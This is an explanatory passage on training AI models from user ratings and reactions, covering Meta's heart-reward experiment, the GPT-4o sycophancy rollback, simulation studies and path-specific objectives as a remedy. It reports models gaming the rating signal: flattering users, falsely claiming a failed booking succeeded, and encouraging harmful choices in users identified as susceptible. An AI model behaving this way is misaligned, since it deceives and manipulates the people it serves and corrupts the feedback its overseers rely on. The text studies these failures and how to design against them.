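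Treating silence as a low score keeps every user in the data, but it makes the reward depend on how readily people react. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* does this by counting each reply without a heart as a negative example. Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, and hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. A baseline computed from the request can correct for these differences between topics, but not for a reply that prompts people to react without being more useful.

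### What happens when assistants train on user reactions

Meta's experiment shows how such replies emerge. The team trained three versions of its assistant, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on the predicted chance of a heart, and tested each on at least a million live prompts. The 0.1 weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, but scores from a separate helpfulness model, trained on annotators' preferences, fell by 4%. With the 0.3 weight, the rate of hearts rose by 28% and helpfulness scores fell by 16%.

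The assistant also learned to say goodbye more often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the smaller weight and 2.8% with the larger one, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, but the farewell was mostly a sign that the conversation had gone well, since people often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation. The user's last message often shows that they are about to leave, so the team might have avoided some of this by training the reward model on hearts beyond what that message alone predicts.

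In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This early assessment covers several simultaneous changes, so it does not show how much the ratings contributed.

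The A/B tests before the launch had looked good because users liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and began withdrawing it within days. The company's first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

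Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced much worse behaviour in simulations. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another test, it learned to encourage users who were unsure about trying something harmful, because those who went ahead enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation higher. The user's decision is a mediator here, and the model earned its reward by changing it.

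When only 2% of the simulated users responded well to harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. A baseline for each user would not prevent this, because it is computed before the reply and so removes none of the reply's effects on the rating, including a rise caused by manipulation.

Other safeguards had mixed results. Adding safety data had little effect, even in one test where it made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated ratings are unrealistic in places, and some of the users were designed to reward bad behaviour. The results show what training can do with such users, but not how many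 real users resemble them.

### Experiments with people

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than other responses and trusted the sycophantic model more.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned about 400 people to one of four versions of the same model. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, two had instructions to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. Yet participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. In the half of the study where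 people wrote emails with the assistant's feedback, the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

The two sycophantic versions did not get significantly higher ratings than the version without instructions. That version already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, so more flattery may have had little room to raise ratings. The constant 0.6 stars in the flattery example is therefore too simple, and the larger risk may be that users give an assistant lower ratings for disagreeing.

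Single conversations can't show whether an assistant changes its users over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day, each with a different assistant (sycophantic, neutral or challenging), and a fourth group used none. People with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood from the start, and this feeling grew faster than it did with the neutral one. The assistants kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the growth must have come from a change in the users.

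A user who feels more understood each week will presumably rate later conversations higher, as in the example with mood. A running average would absorb that rise, while a frozen average would credit it to the agent. But the sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real-life social contacts, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group. This difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure, but ratings of the assistant would not reflect it at all, so no way of dividing up those ratings could count it against the agent.

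### Removing a causal path on purpose

A designer may decide that an agent should get no credit for what it achieves by influencing a user's mood or beliefs. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) formalize this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Political beliefs are one of their examples. They train the agent on the effect its action would have if the delicate part developed as it would after some default action.

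With mood as the delicate part, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

E[R(a, M_ā)],

where ā is the default action and M_ā is the mood that would have followed it. In the flattery example, with a neutral reply as the default, the mood stays the same whatever the agent does. Flattery then changes the rating by −0.2, and the gradient is −0.05, just as it was after subtracting mood.

The two methods differ when mood changes the effect of later actions. Suppose a joke in the second reply adds 0.3 stars if the user is in a good mood and subtracts 0.3 otherwise. The agent jokes if flattery has put the user in a good mood, and skips the joke if the user is in a poor mood without it. Subtracting the 0.6 stars that mood adds directly still leaves flattery with a credit of −0.2 + 0.3 = +0.1, so the agent learns to flatter in order to joke. The path-specific objective evaluates the second reply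 in the mood that would have followed a neutral first reply. The agent skips the joke in that mood, so flattery's credit stays at −0.2.

The agent can still respond to a good mood that it did not set out to create. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path, but it takes the short one if the person ends up in the river by accident. Similarly, an assistant that avoids flattery could joke with a user who arrives in a good mood.

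They also tested the method on a simulated recommender whose users become more interested in whatever it shows them. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift without noticeably reducing recommendation accuracy. It did not stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some.

Farquhar and colleagues take this last result as a warning. Their method removes the agent's incentive to influence the delicate part, but it cannot prevent side effects. It is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They find this plausible for political beliefs, which already withstand many influences, but stability is hard to prove. For example, in a conversation about someone's marriage, an agent that is only trying to reply clearly could still do damage.

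Estimating the objective is difficult too. It requires a causal diagram, some measurement of the user's state and, beyond a single step, information that no experiment can supply. Suppose the first reply solves the user's problem. This raises the rating directly, which should count, and also indirectly, by improving the user's mood, which should not. Measuring only the direct effect would require a user whose problem is solved but whose mood is what it would have been if the problem were unsolved. A simulator can calculate that combination, but nobody can create it with a live user. Designers can use approximations, such as holding mood at its starting level, and these still remove the incentive to influence mood if the held value does not depend on the agent's action.

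Cutting a path also removes any penalties that act through it. A rude but slightly more accurate answer might lower the rating by 0.6 stars through mood and raise it by 0.1 through quality. With mood held fixed, the agent gets +0.1 and learns to be rude. Deciding what counts as delicate is therefore a moral choice, as Farquhar and colleagues say, and a designer might make it differently for a tutor than for a companion app. Williams and colleagues doubt that any such remedy proposed so far is sufficient without unrealistic assumptions.

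### Checking a variable before subtracting it

A team that wants to subtract a variable should first test whether the agent affects it. The most direct test is to randomise the agent's actions and compare the variable's later values across those actions. Action centring depends on random choices, so a system that uses it already has suitable data. With free text, where no two answers are alike, a team can randomise the instructions instead, as Naveed and Fain did.

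The result should be compared with a tolerance in stars, because a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be large. In the example with two replies, mood has a variance of 0.25 among users who got the same first reply. With 50 users per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.2 stars on each side of the estimate, which is half the effect of a better answer. Reducing that margin to 0.04 stars, a tenth of the effect, takes about 1,200 users per group.

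Testing one reply at a time will miss effects that build up, like the persistent mood that passed the search algorithm's threshold. A longer experiment like Ibrahim and colleagues' can reveal these effects if it has enough users. They found an effect on social satisfaction of about 0.2 standard deviations, and an experiment needs around 390 users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. Such a test is needed for mood, patience, trust and a user's average rating, but hardly for outages and weather.

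After training, the team can randomly assign users to a policy that learned from adjusted ratings or one that learned from unadjusted ratings, and compare what both groups do over a long period. The comparison should not adjust for variables that the policies could have changed, but it can adjust for ratings that users gave before the assignment, as in CUPED. The team should also compare the share of conversations that get a rating, because a difference would suggest that one policy is changing who rates.

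In the example with two replies, training on ratings with mood subtracted does not reward a policy for being friendly. If the policy still opens with a friendly reply half the time, its ratings average 0.3 stars less than those of a policy that always opens with one. About 360 ratings of each policy are enough to estimate this difference with a standard error of 0.1 stars. The adjusted ratings would show no difference, however many the team collected, because the adjustment removes exactly what distinguishes the two policies.

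Unadjusted ratings can show that subtraction removed credit the agent had earned, but not whether that credit was worth giving. The sycophantic GPT-4o, for example, looked like an improvement when judged by such ratings. The comparison therefore also needs outcomes that don't depend on the user's approval, such as whether the code runs, whether the answer was correct, or how the user is doing a month later.
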